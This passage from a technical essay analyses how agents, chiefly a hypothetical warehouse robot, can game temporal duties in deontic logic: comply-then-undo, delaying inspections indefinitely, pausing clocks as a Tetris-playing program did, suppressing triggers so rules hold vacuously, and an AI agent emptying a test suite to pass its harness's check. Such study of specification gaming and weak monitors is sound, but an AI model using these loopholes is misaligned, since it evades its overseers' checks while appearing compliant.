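The two approaches differ only at the deadline step. Suppose the limiter goes off at the same step as the technician arrives. Broersen counts an achievement at the deadline step as in time, so the robot complies. Under the maintenance formula above, the robot is one step short of complying.

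Broersen justifies the definition by noting that an agent can comply with a duty to achieve ρ before δ either by bringing about ρ or by holding off δ for as long as ρ has not happened. For the limiter, holding off the "deadline" means leaving the limiter on, which is what the owner wants. A robot that left it on forever because no technician ever came would be behaving perfectly. But the logic does not distinguish this robot from one that avoids heavy loads forever to escape an inspection.

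In the rewritten duty, bringing about ρ means getting the technician to arrive, so the reduction also shows that a robot can comply with a maintenance duty by ending it.

### How a robot can game each type

Suppose the robot earns 10 per step at full speed and 6 with the limiter on, so it loses 4 on each limited step. The maintenance duty requires four limited steps, for a total loss of 16, while the achievement duty requires only one, for a loss of 4. Under the achievement duty, the robot can therefore switch the limiter on for one step, then drive at full speed on brakes that may be faulty until the technician comes.

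This comply-then-undo strategy works because nothing after the first ρ affects an achievement duty. In Governatori and colleagues' treatment of the marina contract, a payment ends the renter's duty from the next day onwards, with no later check. A renter who paid on day 3 and reversed the transfer on day 5 would therefore have complied, though a court would presumably disagree. Defining ρ as "the money is in the marina's account" instead of "the renter pays" would not help by itself, since the money would still only have to be there once.

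A maintenance duty prevents the robot from undoing its compliance before δ, but gives it a reason to bring about δ early. If the robot can summon the technician at any time, it can have one arrive at step 2, before anyone is free to repair the brakes, and switch the limiter off at step 3. People could exploit the quarantine rule that Soldà and colleagues formalize in the same way, since someone who wants to leave can keep taking tests until one is wrongly negative.

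The telecommunications code has a similar weakness. The ban on credit management action applies while the complaint is unresolved and the supplier or an outside body is investigating it. Going by this clause alone, a supplier that was the only investigator could end the ban by closing its investigation, even if the customer was still dissatisfied.

The owner can avoid this problem by ending the duty at a clock time, which the robot cannot bring forward, or with an event that someone else controls and has no reason to hurry. But when a maintenance duty ends with an event, the general template in Governatori and colleagues' 2007 rules produces the duty only once it is given the time of that event. A monitor applying the template during the run could not derive the duty until the technician arrived, and if no technician ever came, there would be no duty. The formula F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬ρ)) avoids this,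 because it is true as soon as the limiter turns off before any technician has arrived.

A punctual duty cannot be delayed, but it constrains only the steps at which it applies. Suppose the owner reads the robot's settings every 30 steps and requires the limiter to be on at each reading. The robot can switch it on for steps 30, 60 and 90 and leave it off in between.

Reporting dates give banks the same opportunity. Suppose a regulator requires a bank's capital to be at least 4% of its assets and checks this on the last day of each quarter. A bank with $4 billion in capital could hold $120 billion in assets for 89 days, cut them to $100 billion for the last day, and rebuild them the next morning. It would report 4%, although its capital was only about 3.3% of its average assets over the quarter. This is called window dressing. A regulator can make it much less useful by requiring banks to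 report an average of daily figures.

The robot's owner could instead take readings at unpredictable steps. If the limiter takes effect instantly, the robot can still wait to turn it on until it notices a reading. If the limiter takes a step to engage, the robot can be sure of passing only by leaving it on all the time.

### Action before the trigger

The robot may already have done what the duty requires when the trigger occurs. Suppose it must inspect its brakes within 30 steps of a warning, and it inspected them just before the warning came on. Governatori calls an achievement duty preemptive if action before the trigger can fulfil it, and non-preemptive otherwise. Of the 90 achievement obligations in the telecommunications code, 41 are preemptive.

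Some duties make sense only as preemptive or only as non-preemptive. A supplier cannot acknowledge a complaint before receiving it, so that duty is non-preemptive. An Australian law against money laundering sometimes requires people to report a movement of physical currency before it takes place. Governatori treats the movement as the trigger, so this duty must be preemptive, because nobody could comply if only reports made after the movement counted.

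For the brakes, either answer would work, but each can be gamed in a different way. Governatori's definition of a preemptive duty sets no limit on how old the earlier action can be. A robot that inspected new brakes at step 0 has already complied when a warning comes on at step 5,000, and again at every later warning. It therefore has a reason to do one inspection when it takes little effort and never do another.

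If earlier action doesn't count, a robot that inspected at step 4,999 has to inspect again after a warning at step 5,000. This wastes a step. Worse, it gives the robot a reason not to inspect before a warning, even if its brakes seem weak, because it would incur a penalty of 10 and still have to inspect after the warning.

The owner can compromise by counting only recent inspections, for example those from the last 50 steps. The robot then gets credit for inspecting early but cannot rely on an inspection from its first shift. The right limit depends on how fast brakes wear, and it should be shorter if the warning is a sign that something has changed since the last inspection.

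The wording of ρ can also determine, without anyone noticing, whether an achievement duty is preemptive. The violation formula for achievement covers only β and later steps, so the duty seems non-preemptive. That is correct if ρ means "the robot is inspecting its brakes". But if ρ means "the robot has inspected its brakes", it is still true when the warning comes on, so an old inspection counts. The same can happen in Regorous, which carries the effects of each task forward until a later task contradicts them. If an analyst labels the inspection task "brakes inspected", old inspections will satisfy even a duty marked as non-preemptive.

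### Achieving a condition and then maintaining it

An obvious repair for comply-then-undo is to require the robot to achieve ρ by δ and then maintain it for k more steps. If G^≤k ρ means "ρ now and at each of the next k steps", the violation specification is the achievement formula with G^≤k ρ in place of ρ:

F(β ∧ (¬G^≤k ρ U δ))

With k = 2, the limiter has to stay on for three steps in a row, starting before the technician arrives at step 4. Runs A and B now violate the duty because each has only one limited step, while run C still complies. Because k is a number of steps, the robot can't shorten the maintenance period by summoning the technician.

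But the robot can comply by switching the limiter on at steps 3, 4 and 5. It then loses 12 instead of 16, and it drives at full speed at steps 1 and 2, when nobody has looked at the brakes. The technician is already there for two of the three limited steps. A larger k increases the loss from complying without making the robot start any sooner.

The owner can make the limiter start sooner by moving the deadline closer to the warning. If δ is the step right after β, the limiter must come on with the warning and stay on for k more steps, which is a maintenance duty of fixed length. The owner must then set k to at least the longest time the technician might take, or the robot may speed up again before anyone has checked its brakes.

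The formula also lets the robot switch the limiter on and off any number of times, as long as one unbroken stretch of three steps starts before δ. The owner could instead have the first ρ trigger a separate maintenance duty, so that any lapse in the next k steps is a violation. That would prevent the repeated switching, but it would also penalize a robot that restarted its limiter in time after it failed one step in.

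Another problem arises when the owner needs ρ to hold from the deadline onwards. Suppose visitors arrive at step 100 and stay for 20 steps, and the owner wants the limiter on throughout their visit. "Achieve by step 100, then maintain for 20 steps" allows the robot to switch the limiter on at step 50 and off at step 71, because the 20 steps count from the achievement, not the deadline. The owner should instead make the visitors' arrival the trigger and write the violation as F(δ ∧ ¬G^≤20 ρ). The robot can then have the limiter on or off before step 100, but it must have it on when the visitors arrive and leave it on for the next 20 steps.

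## Duties without a deadline and how they are postponed forever

An achievement duty that states no deadline δ amounts to F ρ, which only requires the agent to bring about ρ eventually. Examples are the robot's duty to inspect its brakes eventually and a promise to repay a friend "some day".

### The argument that achievement duties need a deadline

Broersen considers an obligation to stop smoking at some time in the future, which can be written as O F stop_smoking. Someone under this obligation who is still smoking after a year, or after ten, can say that they will stop later, and nothing that has happened so far contradicts them. There is therefore never a time at which they have violated the obligation. Broersen expects most deontic logicians to agree that an obligation nobody can violate is no obligation, which would make O F ρ void, like O(ρ ≤ ⊥). He concludes that an achievement duty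 must refer to some condition under which the agent violates it, which δ provides.

He also has a practical reason. An artificial agent consults its obligations in order to decide what to do. If none of its choices would violate an obligation, that obligation can't affect the decision.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk make the same point about a seller who must hand over a receipt once the buyer has paid. Without a deadline, the seller can always say she will do it later. Their norms therefore include a time to fulfil that runs from the trigger, such as one day from the payment. A time of zero gives a punctual duty, like that of a hotel employee who must have the entrance unlocked whenever a guest is standing at it.

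People often leave the deadline out and still understand each other. A puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm begins with a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. Broersen formalizes this duty with a deadline, "too late", which becomes true after exactly n steps. He notes that the sentence gives no value for n, but thinks some value is part of what we take it to mean. A human helper can usually estimate when help would come too late. A robot that maximizes reward subject to F ρ has no basis for estimating n, so its owner has to supply it.

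### What a monitor can report

The smoker's excuse works because F ρ is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, so a run-time monitor can never report a violation of it. The monitor can only report "not yet" until ρ occurs and "fulfilled" once it does. If the robot must inspect infinitely often, written G F ρ, the monitor can't report fulfilment either, because the robot might stop inspecting after any number of inspections.

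*Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* includes a hospital scenario in which a doctor must share a treatment plan with a patient after the patient's lab results are ready, with no deadline. The software treats the duty as "active" from then on and "not satisfied" until the doctor shares the plan, but the duty can never become "violated" or "expired". The compliance check looks for obligations that are both expired and violated, so a hospital where the doctor never shares the plan always passes.

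The label "not satisfied" is still useful, because the hospital could list the duties that have had it longest and ask the doctors about them. But if the hospital decides that 40 days is too long, it has set a deadline, and it should write the deadline into the rule so that the doctors (or the software agents working for them) can plan for it.

### Fairness and the burned library book

Broersen considers two objections to his argument. The first is that designers do impose achievement duties without deadlines, and that their designs can violate them. For example, a designer may require an agent to divide its attention fairly among its goals. Broersen replies that this obligation is a specification for the designer to meet. The agent did not choose its design, so the obligation plays no part in the agent's decisions.

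According to this reply, F ρ is still a reasonable requirement for a program. A designer can read the program, whereas a monitor only sees what it does. If the robot's program contains a loop in which it hauls forever, the designer can find the loop and prove that the robot will never inspect.

In *Event Systems and Access Control*, Méry and Merz interpret an obligation as a liveness property and give rules for proving that a system satisfies it. Under their strict reading, the required action must eventually follow whenever the obligation arises. Their weak reading also lets the obligation end if the condition behind it no longer holds. For instance, a bank client who owes money must keep paying instalments, but the weak reading releases a client who clears the loan early with an extra payment. They grant that liveness may be too abstract for some applications, where a deadline such as the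 end of the month would be more natural.

The second objection is that an agent can make an obligation impossible to fulfil. Someone obliged to shake hands with President Bush some day could cut off their own hands, and someone who must return a library book some day could burn it. Both seem to violate their obligation at an identifiable moment, even though neither obligation has a deadline.

This is consistent with Alpern and Schneider, whose definition allows any sequence of states as a continuation, including one in which the ashes turn back into a book. If we count only continuations that could really happen, the fire rules out every one in which the borrower returns the book, and a monitor whose model of the world includes this can report a violation. So where some actions are irreversible, "return the book eventually" includes a safety requirement not to make returning it impossible.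 What counts as impossible depends on the monitor's model. Broersen notes in a footnote that if we could reproduce exactly the same book, burning it would apparently not have destroyed the possibility of complying.

Broersen accepts the objection but gives two reasons to want deadlines anyway. First, an agent cannot destroy its ability to stop smoking, so at least some achievement duties can't be violated by destroying the ability to fulfill them. Second, if burning the book were the only way to violate the duty to return it, the duty would amount to not destroying the book, which is a contrived reading because the library wants the book back.

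He suggests that a logic could include an optional rule that anyone obliged to achieve ρ is also obliged to keep ρ possible. For the robot, this would forbid wrecking the inspection bay or letting its battery run flat in a far corner of the warehouse. The owner would benefit, because someone could still order an inspection later. But the rule has the same weakness as the formula AG EF ρ, because the robot can obey it and still haul forever as long as the bay stays open.

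The rule has more effect if the opportunity can disappear by itself. Suppose the bay has a 1% chance of closing for good at every step. If the robot must guarantee that an inspection stays possible until it has done one, it has to inspect at once. If the robot only has to avoid making inspection impossible itself, it can keep hauling until the bay closes. After 69 steps, there is about a 50% chance that the bay has closed. Once it closes, the robot can no longer inspect, but it has not broken the rule.

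### Why there is no best time to inspect

Suppose the owner solves the enforcement problem by considering only policies that inspect at some point, then choosing the one with the highest return. With the same rewards and discount factor as before, hauling forever would return 1,000. A robot that inspects once, at step t, gives up 10 at that step, so its return is:

1,000 − 10γᵗ

| Step of the inspection | Return |
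|---|---|
| 0 | 990.00 |
| 30 | 992.60 |
| 100 | 996.34 |
| 500 | 999.93 |
| 1,000 | 999.9996 |
| never (not allowed) | 1,000 |

Each further step of delay reduces the loss by 1%, so whatever policy the owner picks, another that inspects one step later has a higher return. Returns can get arbitrarily close to 1,000, but the only way to earn the full amount is never to inspect, which the owner has ruled out, so there is no optimal policy.

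Random policies don't help. Suppose the robot inspects with probability p at each step until it has done so once. For any p above zero, it will eventually inspect with probability 1. With p = 0.01 its expected return is 994.97, and with p = 0.0001 it is 999.90, though the robot then waits about 10,000 steps on average. The expected return keeps rising as p falls towards zero, so a series of increasingly rewarding policies that all comply can approach one that never inspects.

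In practice, an owner might accept a policy whose return is close enough to 1,000, say within 0.1. Every policy with a single inspection at step 459 or later qualifies, so the tolerance sets an earliest acceptable inspection but no latest one. If the inspection comes after about step 3,300, ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds the return to exactly 1,000, and a program that compares returns cannot distinguish that robot from one that never inspects.

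The owner could instead make the duty a soft preference by adding a bonus b to the reward for the first inspection. Inspecting at step t then changes the return by (b − 10)γᵗ, and an optimal policy now exists. If b is more than 10, the robot inspects immediately. But if b is less than 10, the bonus does not make up for the lost step of hauling, so the robot never inspects, just as if there were no bonus.

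Suppose the owner instead deducts a fixed penalty of 1 from the total return of any run without an inspection. That run then returns 999, less than a run with a single inspection at step 230 or later. The robot now prefers a very late inspection to none, but there is still no best time to inspect, because later is always better. The owner could never apply the penalty, because at every step the robot might still inspect later.

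### Inspecting ever more rarely

Brakes keep wearing, so the owner needs repeated inspections, and "infinitely often" seems a natural way to word this requirement. An owner who plans to run the robot for years may also prefer to maximize its average reward per step, because discounting makes rewards in the distant future almost worthless.

With average reward, a single inspection makes no difference in the long run. The robot no longer gains by postponing it, but inspecting at step 0 is no better than inspecting at step one billion.

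Repeated inspections do lower the average if they come at regular intervals. A robot that inspects every m steps earns 10 − 10/m per step, which is 9.67 if m is 30 and 9.99 if m is 1,000. But if it inspects at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time, its average tends to 10, which is what a robot that never inspects would earn. It inspects 11 times in the first 1,024 steps, for an average of about 9.89, and only 21 times in the first 1,048,576 steps, for an average of about 9.9998. The robot still inspects infinitely often, but between the last two of those 21 inspections it hauls for more than half a million steps without checking its brakes.

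Unlike the search for the best time to inspect once, this problem has an optimal solution, which is to comply more and more rarely. Any schedule in which the waits grow without limit has an average of 10, whether or not they double.

*Mean-Payoff Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, 2005) shows that this pattern is general. In these games, player 1 (here, the robot) and player 2 (its environment) move a token around a graph forever. If the play meets a parity condition, player 1 receives the long-run average of the rewards along the way. Otherwise, player 1 receives −∞. A parity condition gives every state a number and requires the lowest number that comes up infinitely often to be even. It can express many requirements, including "visit this state infinitely often".

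Their first example has three states, and player 1 makes all the moves. From a central state that pays 10, the player moves to one of two side states and then returns. One side state also pays 10. The other pays only 2, but the player has to visit it infinitely often. The strategies compare as follows:

- If the player always goes to the side state that pays 10, the play fails the condition and the payoff is −∞.
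- If the player always goes to the required state, the average is 6.
- If the player visits the required state once after every k visits to the other, the average approaches 10 as k grows.
- If the player makes k larger by one in every round, the average is exactly 10.

No strategy with finite memory reaches an average of 10 in this game. With k memory states, the average is at most 10 − 8/(3k), since the play ends in a cycle of at most 3k steps that includes the required state. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that player 1 has an optimal strategy in every mean-payoff parity game, though it may need infinite memory. Roughly, player 1 collects payoff for long stretches and makes short detours to meet the parity condition. Bouyer, Markey and colleagues (2011) prove in *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* that player 2 can play optimally without memory.

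In a related result, *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives* (2009) shows that if player 1 has an optimal strategy with finite memory, then player 1 also has one with no memory. Inspecting at a fixed interval, such as every 30 steps, could therefore be optimal for our robot only if inspecting carried no penalty, in which case it might as well inspect at every step.

Random choices cannot replace memory here. A robot that inspects with a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each step needs no counter, but it averages 9.99 instead of 10. An opponent can increase the memory needed. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (2026) describes a different objective that a player can pursue optimally without memory when only chance is involved, but that requires infinite memory against an opponent, even if the player can randomize.

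Real robots have finite memories, so they can't make their waits grow forever. Bouyer and colleagues apply this to a game where each ordinary step scores 1 and each required visit scores 0. A player with finite memory can put off the visit for at most some fixed number m of steps at a time, so its average score is at most m/(m + 1). But m can be very large. A 32-bit counter can count about 4.3 billion steps, so at one step per second a robot could wait about 136 years between inspections.

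### Bounding the wait

The simplest repair is to set a bound. If the robot must inspect at least once in any 30 consecutive steps, a monitor can report a violation as soon as 30 steps pass without an inspection. An optimal policy also exists, in which the robot inspects every 30 steps and averages 9.67.

Designers don't always know what the bound should be. Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi point out in *From Liveness to Promptness* that the bound may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, or change when the system does. A large bound can also make the specification too big to check efficiently. So designers write plain F ρ and hope that ρ happens soon enough.

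Their alternative is an operator called "prompt eventually", written F_p. A system satisfies F_p ρ if, for some fixed number k, every run reaches ρ within k steps. The designer requires that such a k exist but does not choose its value, and the same k must work for every prompt eventuality in the formula.

Plain F is weaker because each run can have its own waiting time. Kupferman and her co-authors illustrate this with a three-state system. It may stay in the first state forever, or it may eventually pass through the second and then remain in the third forever. A condition q holds in the first and third states but not the second. In every run, q eventually becomes permanently true, and in a run that never leaves the first state, it is true from the start. But a run can take arbitrarily many steps to leave the first state, so no single bound k covers every run.

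Existing LTL tools can check promptness if each step is coloured green or red. The colours must keep alternating, and an unbroken stretch of one colour is called a block. An ordinary LTL formula that requires ρ within two blocks then replaces "prompt eventually ρ". If no block is longer than k steps, the wait is at most 2k.

LTL can require every block to end, but it can't require the blocks to have a common maximum length. They could keep getting longer, like the waits of the robot that inspects at steps 1, 2, 4 and 8. This can't happen in a program with finitely many states. If a block lasts for more steps than the program has states, the program must repeat a state within that block. It could then go round the same loop forever, and the block would never end. So if every possible block ends, there is a maximum length. Checking a system against a formula with the new operator has no higher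 computational complexity than checking it against ordinary LTL.

An agent also can't always control how promptly it fulfils a duty. If the robot has to wait for a free inspection bay, and others may occupy the bay for any finite length of time, the robot can guarantee an inspection eventually, but not within any fixed bound k.

Researchers have applied the same idea to other formalisms. Automata for infinite runs usually accept a run based on which states it visits infinitely often, and Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman (2010), in *Promptness in ω-regular automata*, note that this puts no limit on the number of steps between visits. Similarly, ordinary fairness requires only that an action that stays available eventually happens, while finitary fairness requires that, for some k, it never waits more than k steps.

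*Easy to Win, Hard to Master* (2016) studies games with bounded waits, including finitary parity games, in which every request from some point on must be answered within some fixed bound. If a controller can win, it can do so without memory. But keeping the waits as short as possible may require memory exponential in the size of the game. A designer who asks only for some bound may therefore get a simple controller that answers much more slowly than necessary.

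### What an unspecified bound still allows

Requiring that a bound exist changes nothing for a single inspection. *From Liveness to Promptness* makes the general point that promptness "plays no role in the context of a single computation". If the robot's policy is to inspect at step one million, then k = one million is a bound. Every choice of t therefore satisfies F_p ρ, and there is still no best one.

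For recurring duties, however, a single k must cover every wait in the same run, which rules out the schedule of steps 1, 2, 4 and 8. The next table compares the three wordings for a robot that maximizes its average reward.

| Requirement | Inspect at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Inspect every 1,000 steps | Best average reward | Can a monitor report a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely often: G F ρ | complies | complies | 10 | no |
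| With some bound: G F_p ρ | violates | complies | none; it can get as close to 10 as it likes | no |
| At least once in any 30 steps | violates | violates | 9.67 | yes |

Plain "infinitely often" has an optimal policy, although that policy is terrible for the brakes. When the owner fixes the requirement by adding promptness, as in the middle row, the robot no longer has an optimal policy. Every policy that complies has an average below 10, and another compliant policy with a longer interval always does better.

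The prompt version of the duty, which requires an inspection within some unspecified number of steps k, doesn't help a monitor detect violations. If the robot has gone 1,000 steps without an inspection, k might be 1,001. Any finite record is compatible with some larger bound, so this version of the duty is still a liveness property.

Promptness does make a difference for robots that act at random. *Promptness and Fairness in Muller LTL Formulas* distinguishes between requiring a formula to hold on all runs of a system and requiring it to hold on almost all of them, meaning with probability 1. With probability 1, a robot that inspects with probability 0.01 at every step will inspect infinitely often over an endless run, but it will also at some point wait more than 1,000 steps between inspections, and later more than 10,000. No fixed bound k covers every wait, so the robot violates the prompt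 version of the requirement.

The operator is most useful before the robot starts work. A designer can use it to check that the controller's wait has some bound, work out the bound, and compare it with how long the brakes last. If the brakes last 200 steps and the controller might wait 5,000, the controller passes the promptness check but isn't safe. The designer can then write a limit of 200 steps into the duty, where a monitor can enforce it.

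### Trusting a later self to act

The robot postpones its inspection because hauling yields more reward. An agent can also postpone a task forever without gaining anything from the delay. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call this the procrastination paradox in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, citing a 2013 note by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons, "If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have found a good argument that it will get pressed later anyway. Either way, it gets pressed, so I don't need to press it now." The agent reaches the same conclusion at every step and never presses the button.

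Fallenstein and Soares study the problem in agents that rely on mathematical proof. Such an agent has a default action, here pressing the button, and takes a different action only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To prove this about doing nothing, it has to assume that whatever its later self proves is true. If both selves use the same proof system, that system has to prove its own reliability. By Löb's theorem, any system that proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true" also proves φ. A system that proved this implication for every φ would therefore prove everything, including that the agent can safely leave the button alone.

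If the agent uses standard set theory, which can't prove its own consistency, it can't prove that waiting is safe, so it correctly presses the button. But it also can't approve obviously harmless changes to its own code, because that too requires trusting a later version of itself. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a solution to this problem must not bring back indefinite postponement.

Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers a series of agents that consult an oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what such agents will do. Each agent presses the button if the oracle gives less than a 100% chance that a later agent will. If the oracle ever gave a lower figure, the agent consulting it would press, so the only consistent answer is that the button is certain to get pressed. No agent then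 needs to press it, so the oracle can consistently predict both that no agent will press the button and that it will get pressed.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss some partial solutions. One is a descending series of proof systems, each of which can justify trust only in the next one down. An agent that starts with the seventh system can justify handing over to a later self at most seven times. In the case of the button, this works like a deadline, since the agent can put off pressing it at most seven times.

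Another is an endless series in which each system trusts the next only about claims that some checkable condition holds at every time. The example given is that up to any given time, the AI does not destroy the world. This has the form of a safety property, whereas "the button eventually gets pressed" does not. The agent can thus trust its later selves to keep avoiding a disaster, but not to keep a promise to do something eventually.

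The second solution also extends to agents that discount future rewards. Rewards after a distant enough step can then change the total only slightly, so the agent can express the claim that one plan is at least as good as another in the form the series allows. If pressing the button earns a reward and waiting earns nothing, discounting also makes it best to press now. But it gives the robot a reason to delay, because inspecting takes up a step of hauling, and that loss counts for less the later it comes.

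## Keeping the deadline or the trigger from occurring

A robot that must inspect its brakes before the next heavy load can postpone the inspection for as long as it refuses heavy loads. Whether it refuses them depends on their reward. Suppose each heavy load takes one step and requires a fresh inspection, which takes another step, and the penalty for skipping the inspection is prohibitive. In two steps, the robot can either haul two light loads for a reward of 10 each, or inspect for no reward and then haul a heavy load. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the two light loads are worth 19.9, so the robot refuses any heavy load with a reward below about 20.1. If one inspection covered all later heavy loads, each would only need a reward of about 10.1, because the robot would give up the reward from one step and then gain a little on every later step. An owner who can set these rewards can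 therefore prevent indefinite postponement by making heavy loads rewarding enough.

### Who controls the deadline

Broersen calls O(ρ ≤ δ) a "temporal order obligation" because it requires ρ to come before δ only if δ occurs. His example is the Dutch traffic rule that drivers must indicate before they turn off. A driver who goes straight on never has to indicate, and nobody objects to this.

On this account, the ordering becomes a real deadline only when the agent has no strategy for G ¬δ, i.e., no way to guarantee that δ stays false forever whatever everyone else does. Lacking such a strategy is different from being able to make δ happen. A robot that chooses its own loads can both cause a heavy load and prevent one, but it can do neither if a supervisor alone decides.

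Broersen defines a clock deadline with the formula D(δ, n), which holds when δ is certain to occur in exactly n steps and at no other time. In the CTL notation used above:

D(δ, n) = ¬δ ∧ AX ¬δ ∧ … ∧ (AX)ⁿ⁻¹ ¬δ ∧ (AX)ⁿ(δ ∧ AX AG ¬δ)

Here (AX)ⁿ means "n steps from now, on every path". With n = 2, δ is false now and at the next step, true at the step after that, and false forever afterwards. (Broersen's printed version has no AX in front of the last G. Under his definition of G, which includes the present step, δ would then have to be both true and false at step n.)

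Adding D(δ, 30) to the duty to inspect before δ gives the robot a deadline it can't push back. The weaker formula AF δ already rules out avoiding δ forever, but it sets no limit on when δ arrives, so the robot could still delay it for a very long time. D(δ, n) also excludes any event that happens more than once. Even if heavy loads always came every 30 steps, the owner would have to write δ as "the heavy load at step 30".

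### Stopping the clock

D(δ, n) counts steps of the model, and an agent may be able to prevent those steps from happening. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy published a program that learned to play Nintendo games. It used a recording of a person playing to identify which values in the game's memory tended to go up, then searched for button presses that made them go up further. This worked well in parts of Super Mario Bros. In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces badly, and when the next one was about to end the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

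The game would have been lost within a few steps, but the game's clock, which counts those steps, stops during a pause. The program could pause the game, and doing so did not reduce anything it was maximizing. An agent can also gain by prolonging a run without freezing it, for example if it earns a reward for each step of compliance.

A warehouse robot could do the same if its step counter stopped during standby. It could go on standby at step 29 whenever it had no load to haul and never reach step 30. The progress constraint of Hindriks and van Riemsdijk rules out frozen clocks in a model, but it does not stop a robot from switching to standby. The owner needs to tie the deadline to a clock that runs independently of the robot.

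### Obliged to do everything

Under Broersen's definition, agents have a duty to achieve ρ before δ unless some strategy is sure to reach δ without ρ or a penalty. This gives odd duties to agents that cannot make δ occur. Suppose δ is the robot's next heavy load, and the supervisor alone decides whether to assign one and might never do so. The robot then has no strategy that is sure to reach δ, with or without painting itself green first. It is therefore obliged to paint itself green before the next heavy load, and the same holds for any other action.

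This goes further than the void obligations of the 2004 operator. Here the supervisor may well assign a heavy load to a robot that is not green, and nobody will penalize it, but the obligation still holds.

Broersen removes this result with a "deliberate" version of the operator, which adds the requirement that the agents be able to fail:

O^dl(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) = O(ρ ≤ δ : ξ) ∧ ¬O(ρ ≤ δ : ⊥)

The condition after the colon, ξ, is the penalty. If ξ is ⊥, the penalty can never occur, so O(ρ ≤ δ : ⊥) holds only if the agents have no strategy that is sure to reach δ without ρ. The formula's negation means that they do have such a strategy. The robot with squeaky wheels has no deliberate duty to squeak either, because it cannot reach the dock without squeaking.

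The next table applies both operators to the robot. A penalty follows whenever δ arrives without an inspection, and none follows if the robot isn't green.

| Who or what decides whether δ occurs | Can the robot keep δ false forever? | Plain duty to be green | Deliberate duty to be green | Deliberate duty to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | yes | no | no | yes |
| The supervisor alone | no | yes | no | no |
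| A clock | no | no | no | yes |

In the middle row, the deliberate operator removes the absurd duty to be green, but it also removes the sensible duty to inspect. The robot can't guarantee that it will get a heavy load, so it can't guarantee that it will fail to inspect before one, and under this operator that counts as having no choice. The 2004 operator is better for an owner who wants the robot to inspect in case the supervisor assigns a heavy load. It is based on possible paths instead of strategies, and in all three rows it gives a duty to inspect but no duty to be green.

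Neither operator stops the robot in the top row from refusing heavy loads. The owner can prevent this by adding a second duty, to take a heavy load by step 100. If the robot then goes without an inspection, it breaks the first duty by taking a heavy load or the second by not taking one. Broersen combines duties in the same way in Chisholm's puzzle, where the man must tell his neighbours he is coming before he helps them, and must help them before it is too late. Broersen derives from these a duty to tell them before it is too late. This method works because the final deadline is a clock time. It would fail if the final deadline were another event under the agent's control, such as a score that a game-playing agent can choose not to reach.

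### Triggers that never occur

A system can also satisfy the rule "whenever β, achieve ρ", or G(β → F ρ), without achieving ρ, because the rule holds if β never happens. Engineers know this problem from model checking, in which a program checks all possible runs of a system for violations of a formula. *LASA* (2025) gives the standard example of a system that satisfies "every request is eventually followed by a grant" because nobody ever sends a request.

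When a formula fails, a model checker returns a run that violates it, which the engineer can study. As Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, most model checkers return nothing when the formula holds, although the system or the formula may still contain an error.

In 2001, Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect such cases. Their method replaces part of the formula and checks whether the result changes. If we replace ρ with ⊥, G(β → F ρ) becomes G(β → F ⊥), which means that β never happens. If the system satisfies that too, ρ made no difference and the original formula held vacuously. The test is harder when the replaced part occurs several times in the formula. For CTL, *LASA* gives the problem as co-NP-complete, so no fast general method is known.

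According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now run vacuity checks as a standard step after a formula passes. *LASA*, which uses language models to write security properties for computer chips, also relies on these checks.

The owner can use a vacuity check to find out whether the robot is the reason β never occurs. The owner can run the check on two models of the warehouse, one in which the robot may do anything and one in which it follows its actual policy. If brake warnings can occur in the first model but not in the second, the policy is preventing them.

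An owner who has only logs can check single runs for vacuity, as *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) does. One of its examples requires that any request in the first 5 time units receive an acknowledgement within 10. A recorded run without a request satisfies this no matter what replaces "acknowledgement", so the method classes the run as vacuous. A year of shifts without a brake warning would be cause for concern, though a single such shift is not.

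Vacuity checks are all-or-nothing. If the robot suppresses 99 warnings out of 100 and inspects after the remaining one, the rule passes the check because it was triggered once.

Another approach is to search for escapes before the robot has learned anything. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in *Reasoning about Normative Update* (2013), extend CTL so that it can count sanctions. In their logic, the owner could ask whether this formula holds:

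E^≤0 G ¬ρ

The formula means that in some run with no sanctions, the robot never inspects. This is true in the warehouse, because the robot can haul light loads forever. The answer does not depend on which policy the robot will learn, so the owner can find the loophole at the design stage. A related logic for several agents can express whether the robot can do this by itself. Both kinds of check take a lot of computation in the worst case (the single-agent version is PSPACE-complete), so they suit small models better than large ones.

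None of this is available for many current AI agents. *Bounded Loops* deals with harnesses, the software that runs a language model repeatedly and decides when its task is complete. The harness usually decides this with a hand-written check on the result, such as a test suite. If the check only requires that no test fails, an empty suite passes, and an agent that can edit the suite can empty it. *Bounded Loops* calls such passes vacuous, in the sense used in model checking, and notes that checks of this kind have no equivalent automatic way to detect vacuous passes.

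### Controllers that make their own assumptions fail

Vacuity checks were designed to catch mistakes, but software that builds controllers can satisfy a specification vacuously as a strategy. In reactive synthesis, a designer specifies what the system must guarantee and what it may assume about its environment. A program then builds a controller that satisfies the formula "if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees". The controller can satisfy this formula without meeting the guarantees by making an assumption fail.

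*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as no player is injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Their formal example has a system that must grant every request at the next step:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

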